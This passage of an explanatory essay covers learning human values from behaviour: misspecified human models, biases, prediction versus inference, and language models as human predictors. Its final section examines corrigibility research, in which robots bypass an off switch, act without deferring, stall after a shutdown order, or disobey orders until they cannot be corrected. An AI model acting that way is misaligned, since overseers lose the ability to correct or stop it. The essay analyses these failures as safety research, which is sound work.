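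They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They started the machine with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in more of the imitation. As the mixture came closer to the human policy, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell, with no sudden jumps.

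This is encouraging, but the human model improved in an unusually convenient way, because each step mixed in more of the correct model. A psychologist who adds a theory of one bias, by contrast, may improve some predictions and worsen others. The machine also had to infer only a location.

The theorem also assumes that exactly one θ fits best under the true human model. Hong and colleagues call this a strong assumption and make it because they regard identifiability as a separate question. This assumption sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The divergence compares what a person does with what the model predicts for someone who has that person's *true* values, so no one can measure it without knowing those values. A salad-lover with β = −2 takes cake on 88 per cent of days, exactly as a model with β = 2 predicts for a cake-lover. But the divergence at the true values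 is 1.52, over two hundred times as large as in the previous example. The theorem still holds, because the human model is badly wrong, but no one could detect that error from a record of the person's lunches.

### Errors that leave the ranking intact

A machine doesn't need every number in a reward function to be right if it can still tell good behaviour from bad. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the human model still lead to a reward that is safe to act on. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

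Suppose that cake is worth 3, soup 2 and salad 0, and the machine infers 3, 1 and 0. It meets the weaker standard because it has found the best dish, and it has also ranked all three correctly. But it fails the stronger standard because it would wrongly prefer a coin toss between cake and salad to soup. The coin toss is worth 1.5 on average, which is less than soup's true value of 2 but more than its inferred value of 1.

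The table shows which errors each human model tolerates, given unlimited data.

| Human model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and is most likely to take the best ones | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | At least a wrong weight on randomness | A wrong weight on randomness |

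The optimality model is fragile because it assumes that everything the person does is one of their best options. If they once pick up salad by mistake, the machine infers that salad is as good as cake. The Boltzmann model is more robust. If the person takes cake on 60 per cent of days and soup and salad on 20 per cent each, the machine wrongly infers that soup and salad are equally good, but it still ranks cake first.

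The Boltzmann model can still infer the right preference when it is wrong about how often people slip, but not when a bias makes them usually choose the worse option, as human biases can. The salad-lover who gives in to temptation takes cake on 80 per cent of days, so the model infers that they prefer cake.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that these results have similar implications for training chatbots. It discusses the results alongside the narrower errors of assuming the wrong set of options and misjudging whether someone is teaching.

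None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong dynamics, meaning wrong assumptions about where actions lead. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a *slightly* wrong discount factor would still give a similar ranking, but they later proved that this is not guaranteed.

### How a tiny error can reverse a ranking

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures how differently two reward functions rank policies, on a scale from 0 (the same order) to 1 (opposite orders). Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that someone who acts on one reward function loses little under the other, relative to the largest possible loss. Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated one would be.

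The canteen example shows how this can happen. Suppose any health benefit from salad comes next week, and two people, Anna and Ben, both multiply next week's rewards by 0.9. Anna gets 1 more point of pleasure from cake than from salad, and salad does nothing for her health. Ben gets 91 more points of pleasure from cake, but salad would bring him a health benefit worth 100 points. When they choose, cake is ahead by 1 for Anna and by 91 − 90 = 1 for Ben, so they choose identically.

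At a discount factor of 0.95, cake is still ahead by 1 for Anna, but salad is ahead by 4 for Ben, since 91 − 95 = −4. A machine that assumes 0.95 sees the same lunches from both and infers the same reward, so at that discount factor it must be wrong about at least one of them. A smaller error only requires larger numbers. If the machine assumes 0.901, Ben could have a pleasure of 9,001 and a benefit of 10,000. (Using Ben's own discount factor afterwards doesn't remove the problem, because some rewards that fit his lunches at 0.95 favour salad at 0.9.)

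Wrong assumptions about the dynamics cause similar trouble. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid, where someone who tries to step right goes straight right or along either of the two right-hand diagonals, each with probability one third. One reward function gives 1 point for any of these moves, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. Stepping right is worth 1 on average under both, so a person on this grid behaves the same way whichever reward they have. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours stepping right and the second favours stepping left. A machine that thinks the person is planning for dry ground can't tell which reward they have.

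A third result covers small changes in behaviour of any kind and applies to every continuous human model, meaning one in which a slight change in reward changes behaviour only slightly. Someone with β = 2 who values cake 0.001 more than salad chooses cake on 50.05 per cent of days, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it on 49.95 per cent. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

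Skalse and Abate concede that their proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, where the person has little to lose. Requiring large rewards doesn't solve the problem, since cake could be worth 100 and salad 100.001. But in the canteen example, requiring a minimum gap between the two dishes' rewards would be enough. If everyone prefers one dish by at least 0.5, they take it on at least 73 per cent of days, and a shift of less than 23 percentage points can't make the other dish their usual choice.

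### What happens with simulated biases

Chan and colleagues tested a range of psychological biases. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines how a perfectly rational person values each state:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The value of each action is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The value of the current state, V(s), is the highest of these averages. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

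| Part of the equation | Biases that change it |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities, P | Optimism, pessimism, overestimating one's control over events |
| The reward, r | Feeling losses and gains out of proportion |
| The sum of present and future reward | Judging an experience by its most intense moment |
| The discounting, γ | Steep or hyperbolic discounting, a short horizon |

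The experiment used 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person took up to 30 steps, and the machine computed the exact posterior, so approximation error couldn't explain a poor result. The score was *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine gives to the true reward function. A machine scores 0 if it is certain of the true reward function and 4.16 if it gives all 64 equal probability, and it can score far higher if it is confident in a wrong one.

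A grid example shows why wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality can be worse than keeping the prior. Someone who looks at most four steps ahead sees only a small reward nearby and goes to it. A machine that models this person as Boltzmann-rational assumes they also saw a larger reward further away, so it infers that the near one is almost as good.

Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often worked much better than ignoring the bias. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and steep discounting, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

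The tempted person in the canteen is a small example of the same pattern. Cake-lovers take cake with probability 0.95, and salad-lovers take it with probability 0.80. The machine initially assigns equal probability to the two types and observes one lunch.

| What the machine does | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps its prior | 0.693 |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality, β = 2 | 0.977 |
| Assumes temptation at the right strength | 0.666 |
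| Assumes salad-lovers give in with probability 0.70 | 0.669 |

The machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality does worst because, when people who prefer salad take cake, it comes to assign a high probability to their preferring cake. An error of 10 percentage points in the assumed strength of the temptation barely affects performance.

Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about a person's values than perfect rationality does. In the random problems, every kind of bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses did so at some strength. The same happened in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, in which the driver had to merge between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so inferring the reward from their driving gave a log loss of 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 from guessing.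 Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. This difference lowered the log loss to 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true reward a probability of about one half.

That benefit depends on knowing how far ahead the driver looks. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, which would at least make the bias known.

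### Why the results look opposed

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing errors of different sizes. Treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational is a large error, so the great harm it can do is unsurprising. The small errors in Chan and colleagues' simulations were in the strength of a bias, and these were often tolerable, much as Hong and colleagues would predict. The remaining disagreement is about the discount factor and the dynamics, where Hong and colleagues prove that a small error has a limited effect and Skalse and Abate prove that it can have a large one.

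Both theorems are correct because they allow different reward functions. Suppose we fix the pleasure the person gets from cake at 2 points more than from salad, so the machine has to infer only salad's health benefit, h. If the person values cake 1 point more than salad when choosing, then 2 − γ · h = 1, where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9 gives h = 1.11, and one of 0.95 gives h = 1.05, so a small error in the discount factor leads to a small error in h.

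If the machine has to infer the pleasure as well, Ben's values become possible. Raising the pleasure by 90 and the benefit by 100 doesn't change the choices of someone with a discount factor of 0.9. The probability curve is flat in that direction, so c is zero and log-concavity fails. The reassuring theorem's assumption therefore excludes the rewards that the alarming theorem relies on. Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for leaving this assumption mostly unexamined, an omission that matters most in this case.

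The choice of distance also affects the results. The table compares three errors about how much more cake is worth than salad.

| True advantage of cake | Inferred advantage | Squared error | Ranking | Value lost per lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 81 | Correct | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | Reversed | 0.01 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | Reversed | 1 |

Squared error is largest for the mistake in the top row, which is harmless. The ranking-based distance is 1, its maximum, for both reversals, although one is a hundred times as harmful as the other. Hong and colleagues chose squared error because a designer may not know where the machine will later use the reward, and some environments could magnify any small disagreement. The last column matters most to someone who only wants lunch, and neither measure tracks it closely.

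The theorems about rankings also describe the worst case, so a single pair of rewards like Anna's and Ben's counts against a human model even if almost nobody has values like Ben's. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes a way to account for probabilities. Suppose a designer can name a set of plausible rewards that contains the true one with probability 0.95, and the machine chooses only from that set. If the human model is robust within the set, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with probability at least 0.95.

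Recent positive results restrict the rewards in a similar way. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and let the machine choose the dynamics under which it observes an expert. After n rounds, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, across all the dynamics the machine could choose from. If the machine assumes the wrong temperature, their counterpart of β, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a bound in which the bias from mistaken beliefs shrinks with the square root of the error in those beliefs, so cutting the bias to a tenth would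 require cutting the error to a hundredth.

How much weight the worst case deserves depends on how common values like Ben's are. Many temptations have the same form as his, even though his numbers look contrived. Someone who smokes or borrows at high interest may weigh a large benefit now against a large harm later and find the two almost balance. In such cases, a small error about how they discount the future can determine whether the machine infers that the habit is good for them. Landing a spacecraft involves no such balance, so the Lunar Lander results are weak evidence about temptation.

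### What would settle the question for real people

This is hard to test on people because no one has an independent record of their values, which is why Chan and colleagues used simulations. An experimenter could ask people to describe their reward functions and compare the answers with what a machine infers. But the experimenter would need a theory of people's biases to interpret those answers, and the comparison wouldn't expose an error in that theory.

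Experimenters can avoid this by assigning the goal, as they did in Lunar Lander. Schwarzer and colleagues, who regard reward inference as highly brittle when the human model is wrong, train their system on data from tasks with assigned goals. Such data could also test the theorems. Researchers could pay people for choices in which a large immediate payment nearly balances a large delayed one, varying the amounts and keeping them out of the machine's input. They could then infer the amounts from people's choices, using increasingly accurate human models, and measure how much money people would lose if the machine chose for them in a new task.

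If the losses shrank steadily as the models improved, even for these finely balanced choices, that would support Hong and colleagues' optimism much more strongly than the landing pads do. Sudden large losses from nearly correct models would show that the worst case occurs in practice. The experiment would have to run over many sessions because people get better with practice, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that most human models assume a fixed policy.

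Success with assigned goals might still not carry over to people's own goals. For example, someone may be patient when deciding about an experimenter's money but impatient for a cigarette. To run the same test on smoking, researchers would first have to make a normative assumption about what the smoker really values, such as that it is whatever the smoker says after careful thought.

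## Whether predicting people better means knowing their values better

Researchers can check a human model's predictions against what people do next, but they have no such check on the values it infers. This makes predictive accuracy a convenient measure of progress, but a machine that predicts people better may not infer their values more accurately.

### Why perfect prediction is not enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" version of the problem because the machine has nothing left to learn about behaviour, but he thinks it is still far from solved.

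His reason is that an assistant should sometimes do better than the person it helps. He writes that a perfectly accurate model "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on the person, the assistant also needs a model of their errors to determine which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to drop.

Suppose the person in the canteen values cake at 1 and salad at 0, and takes cake on 88 per cent of days. Three machines predict these lunches equally well but score differently when they do the ordering. One copies the person and scores an average of 0.88 points per lunch. Another assumes β = 2, treats the salads as mistakes and orders cake every day, scoring 1. The third assumes β = −2, treats the cakes as mistakes and orders salad every day, scoring 0.

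Christiano accepts that a simple model of human error can work in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that psychologists will find it easier to describe how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals than to describe their behaviour in full. He thinks any principled answer to what the human brain optimises is most likely to be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants an assistant to pursue.

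Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a formal version of this argument, using degenerate pairs that all predict behaviour perfectly. But a designer who has assumed that β is positive, or that people are close to optimal, might still hope that each improvement in prediction also improves the inferred values.

### Good predictions from the wrong explanation

Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn against relying on better predictions of people's actions to give a better account of their values. Training a model to predict actions directly rewards accuracy about the actions, but not about their hidden causes, such as a person's plans, beliefs and values.

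They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person plans and misses two days, it is less accurate than the first model. A machine that chose between the models by accuracy would infer that the person likes the task. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the machine would predict that the person would ignore it.

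A stricter score makes this mistake less likely. Suppose the first model gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day. It then gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or 0.0037. If the second model gives each day's actual choice a probability of 0.95, it gives the record 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.0059, and scores higher. At 0.94 per day it would score lower, with 0.0021. Steinhardt and Evans accept that understanding a person's goal may lead to finer predictions, but they note that a similar hope failed in language modelling. Linguists think that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as a chain.

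In another example, someone has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last day. Writing is tedious, so they lose 1 point for doing it. Steinhardt and Evans gave this record to a model that assumes noisily optimal choices. An optimal person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, so after six days of waiting the model assigned a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to them, which fits their behavior on all six days. When the person finally wrote the paper, the model attributed the whole record to noise, and its estimate of the paper's value returned roughly to where it had started. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to the person not caring about the paper.

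More varied observations would help in both examples, because the rival explanations predict different behaviour when a shortcut appears or the deadline arrives. They would not help with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the risks, or believe that he would start again whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking still predicts his behaviour accurately in many situations, including imaginary ones. Steinhardt and Evans nevertheless think that an assistant should avoid encouraging the habit, for instance by not offering him cigarettes at random moments. They say that people judge whether Bob values smoking by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is hard to write into a model.

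They conclude that predicting someone's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values. Bob's case shows why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary because a friend may know that someone wants to stop smoking without being able to predict which days that person will buy cigarettes.

### A better predictor that infers worse

Milli and Dragan prove with nine observations that a human model can predict behaviour better than its rival and infer goals worse. Their example uses abstract symbols, but it can be set in the canteen. Three of the nine diners value cake, and they take cake twice and soup once. The other six value salad, and they take soup twice and salad four times. Two human models give these probabilities:

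| | Cake | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, if the person values cake | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, if the person values salad | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, if the person values salad | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each model's prediction score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine choices, given what each diner really values. The first model scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 64/19,683, and the second scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 16/19,683. The first model therefore predicts better, giving the nine choices four times the probability that the second does.

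Now suppose a machine sees only the dishes and starts with even odds on each diner's values. Under both models, cake and salad identify the diner's values with certainty, so only the three soups matter. One of them went to a diner who values cake and two to diners who value salad. The first model gives each possibility a half, so the probability it assigns to the true values is (1/2)³, or 1/8. The second gives one third to "values cake" and two thirds to "values salad", and scores 1/3 × (2/3)², or 4/27, which is higher. (Milli and Dragan print the exponent as 3. That would make the second score lower than 1/8 and refute their claim, but with three soups the exponent is 2 and the claim holds.)

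The example depends on a poor prior. The machine starts with even odds, but twice as many of these diners value salad as value cake, and the second model's exaggerated link between salad-lovers and soup happens to make up for the error. If the machine started with one third for cake and two thirds for salad, the first model would score 4/27 (0.148) and the second 16/125 (0.128), and the better predictor would also infer better. In general, no model infers better on average than one that has the right prior and is exactly right about how people with each set of values behave.

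But designers have to choose between models that are all partly wrong, and then the two scores can diverge even with the right prior. Suppose that 90 per cent of diners take a tray from the left-hand pile, whatever they value, and that 88 per cent take whichever of two dishes they value more. One model gives the right probabilities for dishes but treats the choice of tray as a coin toss, while a second gives the right probabilities for trays but treats the choice of dish as a coin toss. The second model gives the average day's choices a slightly higher probability (0.36 against 0.35, as a geometric mean), but an assistant using it can never learn which dish anyone prefers. Capturing any regularity in behaviour improves a model's predictive score, whereas inferences about values depend only on how the probabilities it gives to behaviour differ between one set of values and another.

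The blended model that failed to improve Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot is a similar case. In the blend, a person follows the pedagogic model at each step with probability α and the literal model otherwise. For people who were trying to teach, α = 0.5 fitted best, but even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. One likely reason is that each pure model treats some of people's actions as almost impossible, and a small share of the other model corrects this.

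Milli and Dragan suggest fitting human models directly for inference. This is harder to compute, because the probability of one goal depends on how well every other goal explains the behaviour. It also requires examples in which the researchers already know the goal.

### Accurate moves and worthless rewards

The same divergence appears on a larger scale in the gridworld experiments in which Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's planner. They also tested how well each method predicted moves in new gridworlds, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

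| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Known rewards first | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Joint training, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Alternating training, no such start | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Joint training, no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

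Alternating training adjusts the network and the rewards in turn instead of together. Without a near-optimal start, it predicted moves about as well as the method that learned from known rewards, but its inferred rewards led the machine to incur penalties. Joint training without that start scored 2.6 per cent with each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred depended little on the demonstrator. The training did not favour one division between planner and reward over another if both predicted the moves equally well.

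The exact planner gave the opposite result. Shah and colleagues point out that several moves are often equally good, which makes it hard to predict moves with high accuracy. Someone heading for a square up and to the right can usually go up first or right first, so a machine can infer the destination correctly and still mispredict the next step.

In the first four rows, prediction and value rise roughly together. Those methods all use the same kind of network, and each is given either an assumption about the demonstrator's rationality or some of the rewards. A few simulated results can't establish a rule, but these are consistent with a limited version of the designer's hope, in which better prediction helps once some other assumption has separated values from errors.

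### Language models as models of human choice

Large language models have learned from a great deal of writing about what people do and why, so they might supply the human model that designers have struggled to write. The first difficulty is that they can be poor at predicting people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule of always taking the gamble with the highest expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to people's choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose.

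An assistant with this human model would in effect assume too high a β, and so read too much into people's mistakes. But the language models did much better when Liu and colleagues reversed the task. Participants in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Picking that sweet over a bag of two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the participants' ranking at 0.97.

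This is good evidence that GPT-4o interprets choices as people do, but not that either interpretation is right, because the ranking was based only on the choices and nobody measured how much the choosers liked the sweets. The participants' ranking correlated at 0.98 with the inferences of a rational model. People seem to assume that others are more rational than they really are, and GPT-4o makes the same assumption.

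Those models date from 2024, and progress since then has not simply removed the problem. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains when given no explicit instructions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often more rational ones to questions about beliefs. Both studies concern the models' own choices, which may differ from what they expect people to choose.

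Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, directly measured how well language models predict people, using nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Post-training, the stage that turns a model of text into a useful assistant, made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The effect was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the models before post-training got better at predicting people. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely changed how well it predicted that participant.

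Further training can also make a language model better at predicting people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and other colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, assigned an average probability of about 64 per cent to the choices of participants who were not in its training data, compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. It did better than those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people well in some new kinds of task, including logical reasoning. However, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that Centaur models performed near chance on a new game and did not reproduce the strategy people used.

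Centaur's input includes the instructions that participants read, such as an instruction to choose the slot machines that give the most points. Centaur therefore predicts how people act when they have a stated goal, which is what the likelihood in an assistance game must do. A designer could describe several possible goals in words, use Centaur to estimate the probability of an observed action under each, and apply Bayes' rule. If the action had a probability of 0.7 for someone who wants points and 0.4 for someone who wants to finish quickly, and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants points would be 0.64. But Centaur was trained on data from people to whom experimenters had given goals, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict how people pursue goals that nobody has written down.

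A model can also predict someone's choice correctly but be wrong about how they weigh the options. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 language models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a plain and a fancy jar of jam, and described the purchase as either a treat or something practical. Every model chose the premium version more often when it was a treat, as people do. According to the psychological theory being tested, people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description showed both changes.

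Suppose a shopper normally gives quality a weight of 0.1 and price a weight of 1, and the fancy jam is 30 points better in quality but costs 4 points more. Its advantage is then 3 − 4 = −1, so the shopper buys the plain one. When the shopper wants a treat, one account doubles the weight on quality, and another adds a bonus of 3 for anything that looks luxurious. Both raise the advantage to 2, so both predict that the shopper buys the fancy jam. If another luxurious-looking jar is 60 points better than the plain one and costs 10 more, its advantage is 2 under the first account and −1 under the second. An assistant with the wrong account would therefore buy the wrong jar. Here, observing a wider range of purchases would expose the mistake.

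Sun and colleagues compared the language models with a theory of human choice, not with people answering the same questions, so flaws in the theory could explain part of the mismatch. They also studied the models' own choices. Their results are a reason to test a language model's account of people's weights separately from its predictions of what people will buy.

### What could stand in for true values

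An assistant needs to understand one person across many situations, but most data sets record each participant doing only one task. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) recorded 591 people doing several tasks each and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The model predicted these choices better than Centaur did.

In a task with two slot machines, Asano and colleagues could calculate each person's regret in points, and it fell from 1.31 to 0.90 over ten rounds. But in a task about how much risk people like to take, there was no correct answer to compare the choices with, so they could check only that people differed from one another.

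Experimenters can supply a correct answer by assigning people a goal, but people may not adopt that goal. Asano and colleagues paid a fixed £5 plus a bonus for good performance, and excluded a person's data for a task if their typical response took less than a fifth of a second. That makes sense for studying attentive choices. But someone who clicks through a dull task to collect the £5 may be serving their own values quite well, and a machine that assumed they wanted points would treat nearly everything they did as a mistake.

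Researchers could also evaluate a machine's inferences by comparing them with people's, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o. A machine that scored well would at least draw conclusions that people find natural. But if the human judges overestimate how rational others are, a machine would score better by making the same mistake.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss a third possibility, relying on the choices people make after reflection. This assumes that a decision tends to fit someone's values better if they have thought about it for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options first. On this view, prediction is sufficient if the machine predicts reflective choices. They also suggest focusing on the predictions that seem most closely tied to a person's goals. For the boring task, that would mean giving extra weight to day 100, or to what the person does when a shortcut appears.

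Researchers could test human models by showing a machine people's quick decisions, such as what to have for lunch or which pension to choose, and having it infer what the same people choose later, once they have had time, advice and a trial of each option. The model that best predicts further quick decisions might well do worse on this test than a cruder one with better assumptions about haste and temptation.

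The researchers would still have to decide what counts as enough reflection, and whose advice people should hear. Bob might spend a month thinking about his smoking and still be in denial about the risks. If he chose to keep smoking after talking to a doctor, some people would conclude that he values it, and others that he needed a longer trial without cigarettes.

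## Whether uncertainty about values keeps the assistant open to correction

An assistant that has misjudged someone's values does less harm if the person can stop it. Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Advocates of assistance games argue that a machine that is unsure of θ has a reason to cooperate, because a person who tries to shut it down probably has information the machine lacks. But the machine's interpretation of that attempt depends on its model of human rationality.

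### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that has a plan but doesn't know what the plan is worth to the person. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off for a reward of 0, or defer to the person. If it defers, it proposes the plan and waits for the person, who knows what the plan is worth, to either allow it or switch the robot off.

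Suppose the plan is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A perfectly rational person allows the plan only if it is good, so deferring to them is worth 0.7. A Boltzmann-rational person makes the right decision with probability σ(β) = 1/(1 + exp(−β)), and deferring to them is worth

0.7 · σ(β) − 0.3 · [1 − σ(β)] = σ(β) − 0.3.

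This exceeds 0.4 only if β is above about 0.85.

| Assumed person | Chance of the right decision | Acting at once | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Boltzmann, β = −2 | 0.12 | 0.40 | −0.18 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Deferring to a noisy person is better only if their knowledge helps more than their mistakes hurt. In this example, that happens when σ(β) is greater than the robot's own probability that the plan is good. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the plan is good would act without deferring to a person with β = 2, since acting has an expected value of 0.90 and deferring 0.83. Hadfield-Menell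 and colleagues regard this as sensible in some cases, such as when a car is driving a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

The robot decides using the β it assumes, which may differ from the person's real one. If it assumes 0.5 and the person's β is really 2, it bypasses them and earns 0.40, when deferring would have earned 0.58. A robot that assumed β = −2 would become more confident in its plan if it saw the person reach for the switch, raising its probability that the plan is good from 0.70 to 0.95.

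The Boltzmann formula also implies that people are very reliable when the stakes are high. Suppose the plan is worth 1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. Acting at once is worth 0.45, while deferring to a person with β = 2 is worth 0.84, because such a person almost never allows a plan worth −10. This is reassuring only if the person can recognise the danger. If the robot assumes that the person can't, and allows 88 per cent of good and bad plans alike, deferring is worth only 0.40 and the robot acts at once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the theory to any belief about the plan and any pattern of human error.

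A robot has more reason to defer when it is less sure what the person wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants achieves less reward for the person, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The argument also assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise the person's reward, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting a robot to do this as a difficult open problem in itself.

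The game lasts one round, and a longer game changes the robot's incentives. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds in which the person rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to shut down. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the robot does better if it skips a turn and then proposes something else. Adding a "wait" button solves this, because a rational person would then press "off" only if no other action were worth proposing. But long plans are hard to evaluate, so people will make more mistakes, and asking them about every small step would make the robot useless.

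### When disobedience helps

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order in every round and chooses whether to follow it. They prove that the best policy, which is again to act on the average estimate of θ, is blind obedience only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns θ, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best action.

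This is good for the person if the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues also examine the case where it is wrong. A robot that acts on the single best-fitting θ takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate. But a wrong β can change the actions of the theoretically optimal robot, which combines the evidence with a prior, because β determines how much weight the evidence gets.

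Leaving out a feature the person cares about is more dangerous than including irrelevant ones. In simulations, robots that left out a relevant feature obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots that considered irrelevant features along with the relevant ones obeyed more than they needed to, but still outperformed one that followed every order.

Such a robot can become impossible to correct. Suppose it serves food and assumes that people want either as much as possible or as little as possible, and thinks the first more likely. Under the first hypothesis, a large portion is worth 1, a medium one 0 and a small one −1. Under the second, the values of the large and small portions are swapped. When someone orders a medium portion, the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings a large one. Repeating the order doesn't help, because a Boltzmann chooser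 would ask for a medium portion with the same probability under both hypotheses.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for this kind of fault. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether, judging by each order alone, it would have chosen the same action. A robot with the right features would nearly always do so, so one that fails the test should stay obedient. The test would catch the fault in the food example, but not a mistake about temptation. If someone who values salad gives in to temptation and keeps ordering cake, every order fits the hypothesis that they value cake, so the robot passes.

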